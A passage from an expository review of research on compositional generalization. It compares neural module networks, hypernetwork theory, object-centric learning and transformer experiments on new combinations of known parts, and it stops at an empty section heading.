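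The designer has to choose the number and type of modules, the connections between them, and the word that controls each one. Early systems worked out the layout from the grammar of the question. Later systems trained a network to predict it, but Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues note in *Systematic Generalization* (2018) that these systems first needed several thousand correct layouts as training examples.

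### What the layout contributed

Bahdanau and colleagues created SQOOP, the set of questions that Willems and colleagues later used to test SyncNet. In the hardest version, each character has only one partner, but the network still trains on a million examples. To rule out a shortcut, every picture where the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no still contains an A to the left of something else and a B to the right of something else.

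The researchers built three networks that differed only in how they connected the same three modules, one for each character in the question and one for the relation. In the tree, both character modules read the image and the relation module reads their results, as in the example with the green object. In the chain, the first character module reads the image, the second reads the first one's result, and the relation module reads the second one's. The third network is a chain in which every module also receives the image.

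On new pairs, the tree was nearly perfect even in the hardest version. The plain chain was barely better than guessing and still did badly when each character had 18 partners in training. Giving every module in the chain the image raised its accuracy to about that of FiLM and MAC, two visual question-answering networks that receive no layout. In the hardest version, FiLM got 34.7% of the new questions wrong and MAC got 13.7% wrong.

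The chain had enough capacity, since it learned the task easily when training covered all pairs. A likely reason for its failure is that its second module never receives the plain image. If B follows only A in training, the module for B learns to work only on the output of the module for A. Five chains trained from different random starts hardly agreed on new pairs, so their answers there were close to random.

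A network with three modules in the wrong order did worse than networks with no layout at all, so the modules themselves contributed little. The gain came from the wiring, which the designers chose because they knew how the questions were built. SyncNet, which receives no layout, also did far worse than the tree in the hardest version. This comparison is rough because the networks and training differ, but it suggests that the layout helps a lot when training covers few combinations.

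### Letting training choose the layout

Each of the three modules has two inputs, and each input can be empty, the image features or the output of an earlier module. That allows 4 wirings for the first module, 9 for the second and 16 for the third, or 576 combinations in all. Bahdanau and colleagues let training choose between only two of these, the tree and the chain. The network averaged the answers of the two layouts, weighted by a trainable probability for the tree.

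They tried this with two types of module. In one, each word has its own convolutional weights, while in the other, all words share the weights and each word only rescales the features. The table gives average results for the hardest version of SQOOP.

| Probability of the tree at the start | At the end, separate weights | Error, separate weights | At the end, shared weights | Error, shared weights |
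|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.89% | 0.00 | 47.54% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.64% | 0.94 | 0.78% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.16% | 1.00 | 0.41% |

The outcome depended mostly on the starting value. Networks that began with a strong preference for the chain kept it, probably because both layouts can fit the training questions, so switching would do little to reduce the training error. A starting probability of 0.1 is also generous, as Bahdanau and colleagues point out, because a harder task would have far more possible layouts. Puzzlingly, the networks with separate weights that started at 0.5 made few errors even though they never settled on a layout.

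More varied training only partly helped. With 18 partners per character, both types of network reached the tree from an even start. From a start of 0.1, three of the five networks with separate weights moved towards the tree, and none of those with shared weights did.

In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree and let each module learn how much attention to give each word of the question. The average error on new pairs was 27.2% with one partner per character, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of the ten networks were almost perfect and one failed badly.

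Bahdanau and colleagues also measured how cleanly the two character modules divided the characters between them. For example, module 1 might give a weight of 0.6 to the first character, 0.1 to the second and 0.3 to the relation, while module 2 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With the relation left out, module 1 gives the first character 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 of its attention, and module 2 gives the second character 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. The score is the lower of these shares, 0.71. It is 1 for a perfect division, 0.5 if both modules split their attention evenly and 0 if both attend only to the same character.

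With one partner per character, networks needed a high score to generalize well. With two partners, many did well with a score of about 0.6, which indicates hardly any division. The second partner therefore replaced much of the information the designers would otherwise have had to supply.

### How finely to divide the work

D'Amario and colleagues gave every network the correct layout and varied the range of sub-tasks that each module covers. For the question about the green object, a network might store one module for all sub-tasks, with "green", "2" or "left of" as an extra input, one module per group of sub-tasks, such as one for all colours and one for all digits, or a separate module for every colour and every digit. The program uses three modules in each case, and only the number of stored modules changes. The designer faces the same choice for the image encoder and the classifier.

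The main dataset, VQA-MNIST, shows handwritten digits with ten shapes, five colours, three sizes and three kinds of lighting. That makes 21 attribute values and 450 combinations. Training always used 210,000 examples, but the number of combinations in them varied. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations.

On new combinations, the networks with one image encoder per group did best in all four types of question. Those with a single module at every stage did worst, and in some cases the gap was about 15 percentage points. Networks with a separate module for every sub-task also did clearly worse than the grouped networks. D'Amario and colleagues checked whether this was because each module received too few examples, but training on ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones. Dividing only the image encoder helped more than dividing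 only the later stages.

A plausible explanation is that a shared encoder learns features for whole combinations, such as a red 7, because they help with questions about both colour and shape. An encoder used only for questions about colour gains less from representing shape. But an encoder used only for the question "Is it green?" may rely on the few digits that happened to be green in training, whereas an encoder used for all five colours needs features that distinguish every colour from the others.

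A variant of SQOOP shows that module networks with a correct layout also need varied pictures to score almost perfectly on new pairs. In the original version, each picture contains five characters, and two module networks got 99.8% and 99.96% of new pairs right after training on questions that gave each character only one partner. When each picture contained only the two characters in the question, their scores dropped to 84% with shared weights and 88.5% with separate weights for each word. If the training questions always pair D with G, D still appears beside many other characters in the original pictures, but only beside G in the variant.

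D'Amario and colleagues also tested their idea on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of questions about three-dimensional scenes. Cubes and cylinders each come in a limited set of colours, and the two shapes swap sets between training and test. The researchers replaced the image encoder of Vector-NMN, the best neural module network at the time, with eight encoders, one for each of eight groups of sub-tasks.

| Test | One shared encoder | Eight encoders |
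|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| New combinations, all questions | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| New combinations, naming a shape | 40% | 52% |
| New combinations, naming a colour | 60% | 67% |
| New combinations, whether two shapes match | 89% | 79% |

The division raised accuracy on new combinations by 4.1 points and lowered it on familiar ones by 3.6. Each encoder still receives the whole picture, so the colour encoder can use shape as a clue. The division is therefore less complete than the proof by Jarvis and colleagues requires, which may be why accuracy on new combinations stayed far below accuracy on familiar ones.

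These differences between networks with the same program are the best estimate of what the choice of modules contributed. The larger gap between module networks and ordinary ones also includes the effect of the program. In an appendix, D'Amario and colleagues report that FiLM and MAC did much worse on new SQOOP questions, but they say a direct comparison is impossible because the module networks receive an optimal layout. The researchers also chose the groups, knowing which attributes the pictures had. A pilot experiment suggested that the module networks lose accuracy when the training programs lack variety.

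### Modules that find their own roles

Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, supplied much less structure by hand. Their network processes a sequence step by step, like the recurrent networks of Lake and Baroni, but it consists of several small recurrent modules, each with its own parameters and memory. At each step, every module compares the input with its own state. The few with the strongest match read the input and update their memory, while the others keep theirs unchanged. The active modules can then read what the other modules have stored.

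The designers set only the number of modules, their size and how many are active at a time. No program or label assigns roles to the modules. The designers justify the division by arguing that the world often consists of processes that run separately and only occasionally interact, such as the motion of balls that sometimes collide. If there are six such processes, an ordinary recurrent network has to learn to set five sixths of the connections between its units to zero, while a network with six separate modules leaves out those connections from the start.

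Goyal and colleagues trained networks to read ten digits, wait 50 steps and then repeat them. They then tested the networks with a wait of 200 steps. Their own network still made no errors when it had five or six modules with two to four active at a time, but the ordinary recurrent network (an LSTM) and the transformer got worse.

Another test used pictures of handwritten digits, presented as sequences of pixels. The networks trained on 14 × 14 pictures, and the table gives their accuracy on larger ones, averaged over three runs.

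| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| LSTM with 600 units | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

At 19 × 19, a network divided into six modules that are all active scores only 4 points higher than the LSTM. Compared with that network, limiting the number of active modules to four raises the score by 17 points, while limiting it to five lowers the score by 13, so one number that designers choose by hand can change the result by 30 points. A designer could have found the best number from the scores at 16 × 16, but might not have found it with only 14 × 14 pictures.

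Goyal and colleagues also tested their network with parts of the design removed. Without the competition for input, it did substantially worse on Atari video games but still beat the LSTM. Without communication between modules, it did poorly on the copying and digit tests. They also trained networks to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight. The modular network clearly outperformed the LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size barely narrowed the gap. All of these tests use longer waits, larger pictures or more objects, so they provide little evidence about the kind of new combinations used in SQOOP.

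### Knowing which parts recur

*Modular meta-learning (2018)* presents supplying structure as little work, because a designer can describe how the network may rearrange its modules in a few lines of code, not much more than an ordinary network needs. But the length of the code is a poor measure of how much the designer has to know. Choosing between a tree and a chain also takes only a few lines, and that choice determined whether the SQOOP networks worked.

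In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) vary how much knowledge of a task's structure they build into a network. Their tasks have a simple, known structure in which smaller functions feed into larger ones. The networks range from a dense one given no information about the task to one whose modules follow the task's hierarchy and are reused wherever the same function occurs. They found that this reuse significantly improved learning efficiency and generalization, and helped modular networks do especially well when data were scarce.

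The result is unsurprising because a shared module gets more training data. If a task applies one function to four parts of the input, four separate modules each have to learn that function from one case per training example. A single shared module gets four cases per example, so 100 examples give it 400 cases. But the designer has to know that the function is the same for all four parts, not just that the task has four parts. If the functions differ slightly, the shared module will be wrong for at least some of them. Neural module networks depend on the same kind of knowledge, since they use one set of parameters for "green" in every question that mentions it.

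### Information supplied during the test

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, supplied information during the test as well as in training. They damaged pictures in six ways: changed contrast, blur, noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. The networks trained on clean pictures and on pictures with one kind of damage, and were tested on 160 combinations of two to six kinds of damage. The pictures came from three collections, which covered 47 different handwritten characters, ten types of object and the faces of 388 people.

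Mason and colleagues compared three approaches. The first was ordinary training on all the pictures. The second encouraged invariance, training the network to produce the same internal code for a picture whether or not it was damaged. The third, the modular approach, trained a network on clean pictures, froze it, and added one module for each kind of damage. Each module learned to turn the internal code of a damaged picture back into the code of the clean one. For a picture that was both blurred and noisy, the network applied the blur and noise modules.

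The modular network had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except faces with two kinds of damage, where invariance training was marginally better. Otherwise, invariance training added little to ordinary training, and neither did much better than chance with five or six kinds of damage. On most of the data, networks whose units responded more similarly to the separate kinds of damage were no more accurate on combinations of them.

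The experimenters gave the modular network, but not the two monolithic networks, a list of the kinds of damage in each test picture. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of the modules from the benefit of the list. A fairer comparison would give the list to the monolithic networks as an extra input, or make the modular network infer the damage from the picture. Both the modular approach and invariance training also needed a clean copy of every damaged training picture, which is rarely available in practice.

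The choice of layer for each module made the results unstable. Mason and colleagues tried every position for five passes through the data and kept the one with the best accuracy on familiar damage. Positions that did about equally well on familiar damage could do very differently on combinations, so the results changed a lot with the random start. The main results come from one of three random starts, which the researchers selected as the most instructive. With another start, the modular network did substantially worse on faces. The researchers also tried training a separate network for each kind of damage to repair the picture itself. This did relatively poorly with two or three kinds of damage but was often the best method with more.

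### What current systems use

Most current systems that answer questions about pictures are large pretrained networks that take in the picture and the question together, and nobody writes a layout for each question. In 2018, Bahdanau and colleagues had already identified two obstacles to neural module networks. They required a lot of knowledge about the task, and ordinary networks often matched them on the usual tests, where the test questions resembled the training questions. Mason and colleagues suggest that large models can be understood as an attempt to train on a dense enough sample of combinations to handle the rest. They add that nobody knows how many combinations the visual world contains or how dense the sample has to be.

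Designers still build modular systems, but usually for other reasons. According to Salatiello, they now mainly want to reuse large pretrained models in different domains without fully retraining them, and to build networks that can handle many tasks and, ideally, keep learning new ones.

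## When a network can find the parts from data

The designers of the module networks for visual questions had to know the parts in advance. Schug and colleagues instead study networks trained only on inputs and correct answers, with no information about which parts a task uses. They ask when the training data determine the parts, so that any network of the right form that fits the data perfectly must also handle new combinations.

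### Teacher and student

A fixed teacher network produces the correct answers, and a student network learns to imitate it. Both are hypernetworks. The teacher has the same form as the hyperteacher that Redhardt and colleagues used for their perceptrons, so a list z sets how strongly each of the teacher's grids, Θ₁ to Θ_M, counts in a task. All tasks share one list of output weights, and the hidden neurons use ReLU or one of a class of smooth functions.

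The student has its own grids and output weights but never receives z. For each task, it adjusts a short list of numbers, ẑ, until its answers fit the examples as well as its current grids allow. Training then improves the grids. In a test on a new combination, the grids stay fixed and the student again works out ẑ from examples. Success therefore means that the student can express the new task with the grids it already has, though it still needs examples to do so.

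### What a perfect fit determines

Even if the student matches the teacher on one task for every possible input, its weights can differ from the teacher's, because several changes to a network leave its output the same. Swapping two hidden neurons has no effect, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights while halving its outgoing one. With ReLU, reversing the signs of the incoming weights in some groups of neurons also leaves the output unchanged, since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u and the differences may cancel. For example, three neurons with the incoming weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 3 for the input (1, 2), and so do three neurons with the opposite weights. Schug and colleagues prove that these are the only possible differences if the two networks have equally many hidden neurons, none of the teacher's output weights is zero and no two of its neurons have incoming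 weights along the same line.

The order of the neurons matters as soon as a task combines grids, because the grids add up row by row, with one row per neuron. If the student stores one grid in a different row order from another, their sum pairs the wrong rows. This is what went wrong in the example with four parts, where the student swapped the entries of parts 3 and 4. The proof shows how shared parts prevent it:

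1. Tasks that use parts 1 and 2 in varying strengths are infinitely many, but the neurons have only finitely many possible orders. Some order must therefore fit enough of these tasks to settle the rest, which are weighted sums of them.
2. Tasks that use parts 2 and 3 also settle on one order. If it differed from the order for parts 1 and 2, the student would need the rows of part 2 in two orders at once, which is impossible when no two of its rows lie along the same line.
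3. The order passes on in this way from one set of tasks to the next, and connected support ensures that it reaches every part.

Training on one part at a time is the extreme case of disconnected support. With three parts and three hidden neurons, each grid's rows have six possible orders. Relative to the first grid's order, the other two have 6 × 6 = 36 possible combinations. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one lets the student combine the parts correctly.

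With connected support, the theorem guarantees compositional generalization, so a student that fits all the training tasks can solve every other task the teacher can produce. The student's grids are then a linear transformation of the teacher's, but each grid need not match a single part. For example, the student might store Θ₁ + Θ₂ and Θ₁ − Θ₂. It can still solve a task with the weights 0.6Θ₁ + 0.7Θ₂ by taking 0.65 times the first grid minus 0.05 times the second, although neither module has specialized.

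For each set of d parts, d + 1 tasks with randomly drawn strengths are enough. The first d contain all the information about the grids, but the student could fit each of them with its neurons in a different order. The extra task is a weighted sum of the others, so the student gets it wrong if the orders differ. Eight groups of three are enough to link 16 parts, and each group needs four tasks, so 32 tasks suffice for all 65,535 ways of choosing which parts to use. Each further group adds up to two parts and four tasks, so the number of tasks grows linearly with the number of parts. However, the theorem assumes unlimited examples of each task.

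The remaining conditions are technical but restrictive. The strengths must vary continuously, an input must contain at least as many numbers as there are parts, and the student must have exactly as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

### Too many neurons or modules

A larger student can fit connected training tasks perfectly and still fail on new ones. Schug and colleagues show this with a teacher that has one hidden neuron and three parts with weights A, B and C. The training tasks use parts 1 and 2 or parts 2 and 3, so part 2 links them. A student with three hidden neurons could store the following weights.

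| Student's neuron | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | B | C | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | B | 0 | −1 |

On parts 1 and 2, neuron 1 gives the right answer, and neurons 2 and 3 cancel. On parts 2 and 3, neuron 2 is right and the other two cancel. But parts 1 and 3 never occurred together in training, and the student can get that combination wrong. If A contributes 2 and C contributes −1, the teacher returns ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, while the student returns ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. The student has in effect given each training combination its own neuron. A network with spare modules can similarly use one module for each training task.

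To find out whether training leads to such solutions, Schug and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher network with six parts, 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, until the loss fell below 10⁻⁷. They then measured how well the student's grids matched the teacher's after the best linear transformation, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was high when the training tasks were connected and noticeably lower when they were not. Students slightly larger than the teacher did better than students of the same size, because spare capacity makes it easier to reach a low loss.

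Making the student much larger worsened the match only when parts were simply on or off. The match fell once the student had more than eight times the hidden neurons and twice the modules. With 16 to 32 times as many of both, it was between 0.67 and 0.85, and a penalty on large weights did not help. When the strengths varied continuously, extra size seemed harmless. The student in the table would also fit continuous strengths, so the theorem cannot explain this result. Schug and colleagues attribute it to a helpful bias in the training process.

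### Modular and monolithic students

The experiments with limited data used a hyperteacher that generates several layers of a network. Each task used between one and K of the hyperteacher's parts, and training excluded a quarter of the combinations. For each task, the students received 256 examples to work out the task and 256 to improve the shared weights.

Schug and colleagues compared four students with similar numbers of parameters. Two were hypernetworks, and the nonlinear one passes the task's code through extra layers before selecting the grids. The other two, MAML and ANIL, were monolithic. MAML learns starting weights for an ordinary network, then adapts all of them to each task in a few steps of gradient descent. ANIL adapts only the last layer. The teacher had eight parts and eight outputs, and the table shows how often each student correctly identified the largest output.

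| Student | Up to 2 parts, training tasks | Up to 2 parts, new combinations | Up to 4 parts, training tasks | Up to 4 parts, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 60.0% | 59.8% | 60.9% | 60.6% |
| MAML | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.0% | 62.8% |
| Linear hypernetwork | 89.9% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 96.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 95.7% |

Schug and colleagues conclude that modular but not monolithic architectures generalize to new combinations. The hypernetworks clearly did better, but the monolithic students lost almost nothing on new combinations because they had already failed on the training tasks. The table therefore mainly shows that monolithic students cannot adapt to this kind of task in a few steps. A smaller teacher with four parts and up to two per task gives better evidence about recombination. On new combinations, MAML fell from 68.4% to 55.4%, while the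 nonlinear hypernetwork fell from 98.1% to 90.9%. Redhardt, Akram and Schug later found that large perceptrons can recombine the parts of a hyperteacher, so not all monolithic networks fail as MAML and ANIL did.

The conditions on the training data mattered, as the theorem predicts. After training on one part at a time, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 95.9% on the training tasks but 30.5% on tasks with two parts, well below ANIL's 56.9%. The hypernetworks also did worse than the monolithic students when one part was missing from training. When the tasks were connected, a linear decoder could recover z almost perfectly from the students' codes, even for the nonlinear hypernetwork, which the theorem doesn't cover. Both hypernetworks also had four times as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher, so the result holds more broadly than the theorem's exact conditions suggest.

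After training on tasks that combined up to two of eight parts, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 77.8% on tasks with four parts and 33.1% on tasks with all eight. The linear one scored 82.6% and 60.6%. A student that met the theorem's conditions would have solved all of these tasks. Allowing more steps to work out the task helped somewhat in preliminary tests, so the grids may be better than these scores suggest.

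Two further environments used tasks that were not sums of weight grids. The first was the preference grid world that Redhardt and colleagues also used. An agent collects coloured objects, and a hidden mixture of up to three of eight preference lists determines the value of each colour. The students received the best routes in 16 layouts and had to predict the value of each move in new layouts. The hypernetworks had a lower error than MAML and ANIL on new mixtures, but their error rose when training kept the preferences in two separate groups.

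The second was a maze in which the agent has to reach an object and perform the right action on it. Five mazes, five objects, two actions and four possible quadrants for the object make 200 goals. The students trained on 150 of them, with a single demonstration of each. On the other 50, the hypernetworks followed the best route more accurately than the monolithic students. Leaving one quadrant out of training hurt the hypernetworks more, which suggests that their advantage came from using the structure of the goals.

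### Why training can still miss the parts

The theorem assumes a student that already has zero loss, and Schug and colleagues cannot guarantee that gradient descent will produce one. Unlimited data does not solve this problem, since Mittal and colleagues trained on fresh examples at every step and their modules still collapsed.

One of their modules could also use the rule's label to get two rules right, which the theorem rules out. In the student of Schug and colleagues, each module is only a stored grid that cannot distinguish between tasks, and the student has no spare modules. The student also combines its grids with soft weights, which avoids the instability of hard routing.

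The theorem also assumes that the designer knows how the parts combine. The student finds the contents of its modules, much as the rule that Boopathy and colleagues used finds projections, but the designer has already decided that the modules add up as weights in one layer. The grid-world results suggest that hypernetworks tolerate some mismatch between the assumed and actual way the parts combine. They provide little evidence about tasks such as the sequences of transformations in *COGITAO*, where each part works on the output of the one before.

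The students also did worse with fewer than 256 examples per task, and Schug and colleagues found that the number of training tasks needed for 90% accuracy grows unfavourably with the number of parts. The theorem's linear count is therefore a poor guide to how much training a real student needs.

### Searching for the structure

*Modular meta-learning* had already presented an algorithm for learning modules without labels, BounceGrad, in 2018. The designer specifies a form such as "the sum of two modules". For each task, BounceGrad searches for modules to fill that form and trains the chosen ones by gradient descent. The search faces the same chicken-and-egg problem as routing.

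BounceGrad uses simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse choice. It accepts a change that raises the error by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls during training. In the earlier example of data along two lines, sending the first line to module B instead of module A raises the error from 0.64 to 4. At T = 4, simulated annealing would accept this switch with probability 43%, which gives B a chance to improve. At T = 0.5, the probability is 0.1%, so the choice of modules is practically fixed.

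The clearest test used sums of two functions from a list of 16, such as the absolute value, a sine wave and the square. BounceGrad trained 20 modules on 230 of these sums, with no examples of a function by itself. Thirteen modules each matched one function, two matched the absolute value, one covered two similar functions and four were useless, so the modules recovered all 16 functions. On a scale where 100 is a mean squared error of 1, BounceGrad had an error of 0.4 with 16 examples of a test sum, compared with 8.0 for MAML and 31.9 for a single network trained on all the tasks.

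The test sums may not have been very new, however. The 230 training tasks came from 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. If these count both orders, there are only 136 different sums, and most test sums would also have appeared in training with the order reversed. This does not affect the recovery of the functions, which is the more impressive result.

The advantage was much smaller on real data, where the designers had to guess the form of composition. When predicting how an object moves when a robot pushes it, BounceGrad had an error of 16.7 against MAML's 18.5 for familiar objects, and 17.1 against 16.9 for new ones. When predicting human movement, its errors were 32.2 against 35.5 for familiar activities, and 77.0 against 77.7 for new ones. Both competitors had several times as many parameters, but the small gaps on new objects and activities are weak evidence that the modules had captured reusable parts.

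### Objects in pictures

For pictures, the natural parts are objects. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) ask when a network that learns only to reproduce pictures will separate the objects and keep them separate in new combinations. The network is an autoencoder, whose encoder turns a picture into a code with several slots, ideally one for each object, and whose decoder rebuilds the picture from the slots.

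The proof assumes that the training pictures show every possible state of each object, though not necessarily every combination. It also assumes that each pixel depends on only one object at a time, that no object splits into unrelated pieces, and that the training combinations form a convex region, one without gaps or dents. Under these conditions, an autoencoder is guaranteed to give each object its own slot if it rebuilds the training pictures perfectly and its decoder lets each pixel depend on only one slot.

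Two steps extend this to new combinations. The decoder has to be additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and adds up the drawings, so it draws an object the same way whatever else is in the picture. The usual decoders in this field are not additive, because they give each slot a share of every pixel and the shares must add up to 1. If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a pixel, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 2, the first slot's share falls to 0.5 even though its object has not changed.

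The encoder also needs training on new combinations, because the original pictures don't include them. Wiedemer and colleagues randomly mix the slots of two training pictures, have the decoder draw the result, and train the encoder to recover the mixed slots from the drawing. This way, the network makes its own examples of new combinations without labels.

They tested these steps on Slot Attention, a popular model in which slots compete for parts of a picture. The pictures showed two non-overlapping shapes on a black background. The table gives R² on new combinations, first for predicting the objects' true properties from the slots and then for rebuilding the picture. Every version scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

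| Version of Slot Attention | Properties of the objects | Rebuilt picture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| And training on mixed slots | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| And a fixed starting value for each slot | 0.94 | 0.92 |

The additive decoder made little difference by itself because the encoder still failed on new pictures. The standard model separated the objects well and scored 0.99 on familiar combinations, but that score did not predict this failure.

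The theory of Wiedemer and colleagues excludes overlapping objects, shadows and anything else that makes one object's appearance depend on another, which they acknowledge rules out most real scenes. In complicated pictures, mixing slots at random could also produce a scene with two backgrounds. Their proof and that of Schug and colleagues guarantee success on new combinations only after training has reached a perfect score.

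### Learning the parts and their order

In tasks that unfold over time, a network can also learn which parts usually follow one another. In *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) use small recurrent networks as modules, and another recurrent network, the gating network, predicts which module comes next. One module is active at each step, and it receives the input and the previous module's hidden state.

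The main test has six rules, each of which shifts the entries of a list of six numbers by a fixed number of places, from zero to five. A task applies three rules in turn. Each rule lasts a fixed number of steps, with three for the two smallest shifts, four for the next two and five for the two largest. The network receives random numbers that are added to the list, and neither the input nor any label identifies the rule.

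The network infers the active rule by particle filtering, which keeps many guesses at once, each a possible sequence of modules. At every step, the network compares each guess's predicted output with the correct output, drops guesses that predict badly and copies those that predict well. During training, gradient descent adjusts the modules and the gating network to make the correct outputs more probable. For a new task, the weights stay fixed and the network only has to find the right sequence.

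After training, the six modules reproduced the six shifts, and the gating network had learned how long each rule lasts. The full model then inferred new sequences from a single run, even when they were four times as long as any in training and it was given the correct output at only a few steps. An ordinary recurrent network with a label for each task learned the training tasks but failed on new ones, because their labels had not appeared in training. A version without the gating network solved new tasks when given every correct output, but failed when given only a few. The full model needed fewer outputs because the learned durations left far fewer sequences to consider between them.

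Connected support probably matters here too. The modules pass a hidden state from one to the next, so they need a common code for it. If two groups of rules never occurred in the same task, each group could develop its own code, and a sequence that mixed them might fail. Bakermans and colleagues did not face this problem because their training tasks mixed the rules freely. Their tasks also closely match the model's assumptions, since the rules are separate, only one is active at a time, and their durations are regular. In other tasks, several parts may act at once or change gradually into one another, and a network that activates one module at a time would have to represent each mixture as a separate part.

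## Whether the results hold for large language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used small networks and tasks whose parts the researchers invented. A large language model is a transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody can list the parts of ordinary text or say which combinations of them a model has seen, so conditions such as connected support are almost impossible to check.

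Two studies from 2026 come closer to large language models by testing transformers, including pretrained ones, on tasks with known parts. In both, "modules" are the functions in a task, but the networks are ordinary transformers without built-in modules.

### New sequences with familiar effects

Pruthi and colleagues argue that many apparent successes come from the design of the test. They trained small transformers to read a list of function names and some letters, then write the result of applying the functions in order. For example, sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, and shift replaces each letter with the next one (z becomes a). Six functions used once each can be arranged in 720 orders. In the basic test, they trained the models on 80% of the orders and tested them on the rest.

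Two sequences of functions are composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a given set. Shift then sort turns "dca" into "bde", and so does sort then shift. The two orders give different outputs only if the input contains a z. Each input is six different letters, so 20 out of 26 inputs have no z. A model that had seen only "sort, then shift" could reuse its answers for "shift, then sort" and be right 77% of the time on a new combination, without having learned what either function does.

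Pruthi and colleagues looked for such overlaps by running every pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs. They linked the pairs whose outputs agreed often enough and treated each linked group as a class. They then compared two ways of dividing the classes between training and test. The table gives accuracy on new six-function sequences for models trained only on final answers.

| Agreement that counts as equivalent | No test sequence has an equivalent in training | Every test sequence has one |
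|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The middle column rises because a strict definition of duplicates misses partial ones. A researcher who removed only near-exact duplicates would measure 84% on seemingly new sequences, although almost all of that success depends on overlap with the training set.

The 4% may somewhat exaggerate the failure. In the two classes the researchers show in detail, most sequences end with the same few functions. Holding out a class can therefore also hold out a way of ending a sequence, which makes the test harder for another reason.

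Their other dataset avoids this problem. Its six functions are random lookup tables that replace each letter with another, and no two sequences are equivalent. After training on a random 80% of the sequences, the models got every training sequence right and none of the new ones, at every sequence length from two to six functions. A transformer with 12 layers instead of three showed a similar pattern.

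The models failed even though the training data contained enough information to work out the new combinations. With two functions per sequence, training uses 24 of the 30 ordered pairs. If "table 1, then table 2" is new, a solver could apply "1, then 4", look the result up backwards in "3, then 4", and apply "3, then 2" to what it finds. Tables 4 and 3 cancel out, which leaves the correct answer. The models apparently stored whole sequences instead. This was feasible because the 576 training sequences of six functions amount to about 15,000 letter replacements, and the small transformer has roughly half a million parameters.

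Researchers often pad short sequences with a function that does nothing, so that all inputs have the same length. This can hide the failure completely. One such function can go in seven places among six real ones, and all seven versions have the same effect. With a random 80/20 split, the chance that the other six versions of a test sequence are all missing from the training set is about 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. Padding raised accuracy on the lookup tables from zero to nearly perfect.

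Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a combination should count as new only if its overall effect is new. This rule is sensible for a test, but the presence of equivalents doesn't prove that a model used them as a shortcut. A model that knew sort and shift would also get both orders right. The older results are therefore ambiguous, and some may be sound.

### Writing out the steps

Models trained on the intermediate result after each function did far better and were almost perfect on new sequences of a familiar length, even with the lookup tables. The written steps separate one function from the next, much as a layout does in a neural module network, and the transformer used them without built-in modules. This matters because many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer.

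These models were less reliable when the test sequences were much longer or shorter than the training sequences. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, which compares how often each function appears in each position, and next to each of the other functions, in training and in the test. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match and grows as they differ more. In the most extreme setting, the sampling weights give a function about a 0.15% chance of taking a certain position in training and a 33% chance in the test.

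Accuracy fell steadily as the frequencies moved apart, for models with and without written steps. Compositional support requires only that each part appear in the training set. A training set can therefore satisfy it even if a part is too rare in the position where it is needed. Redhardt and colleagues saw something similar when a few parts were rare in their perceptrons' training tasks.

A model does not necessarily follow the steps it writes. On the string functions, which have many equivalent sequences, models often gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate steps. On the lookup tables, where such shortcuts are impossible, the scores for intermediate steps and final answers matched. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a related danger with a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians.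 The network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since it has to stop for both. The mistake is invisible until someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, on predicting the output of computer programs. They chose nine programming problems with six solutions each. Some versions of the extra training included four of the six solutions to a problem, and the model then had to predict the output of other solutions to the same problem. Accuracy rose substantially when training included solutions to the same problem and only slightly when it did not. Replacing function names with random strings made no difference, so the model wasn't just recognizing names.

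This is the study's most realistic experiment but its least controlled, because the solutions used different libraries and methods. The researchers do not claim equivalence was the only cause of the gains. The experiment also used only nine problems and one fairly small model, a narrow basis for conclusions about the largest systems.

### Recombining steps of reasoning

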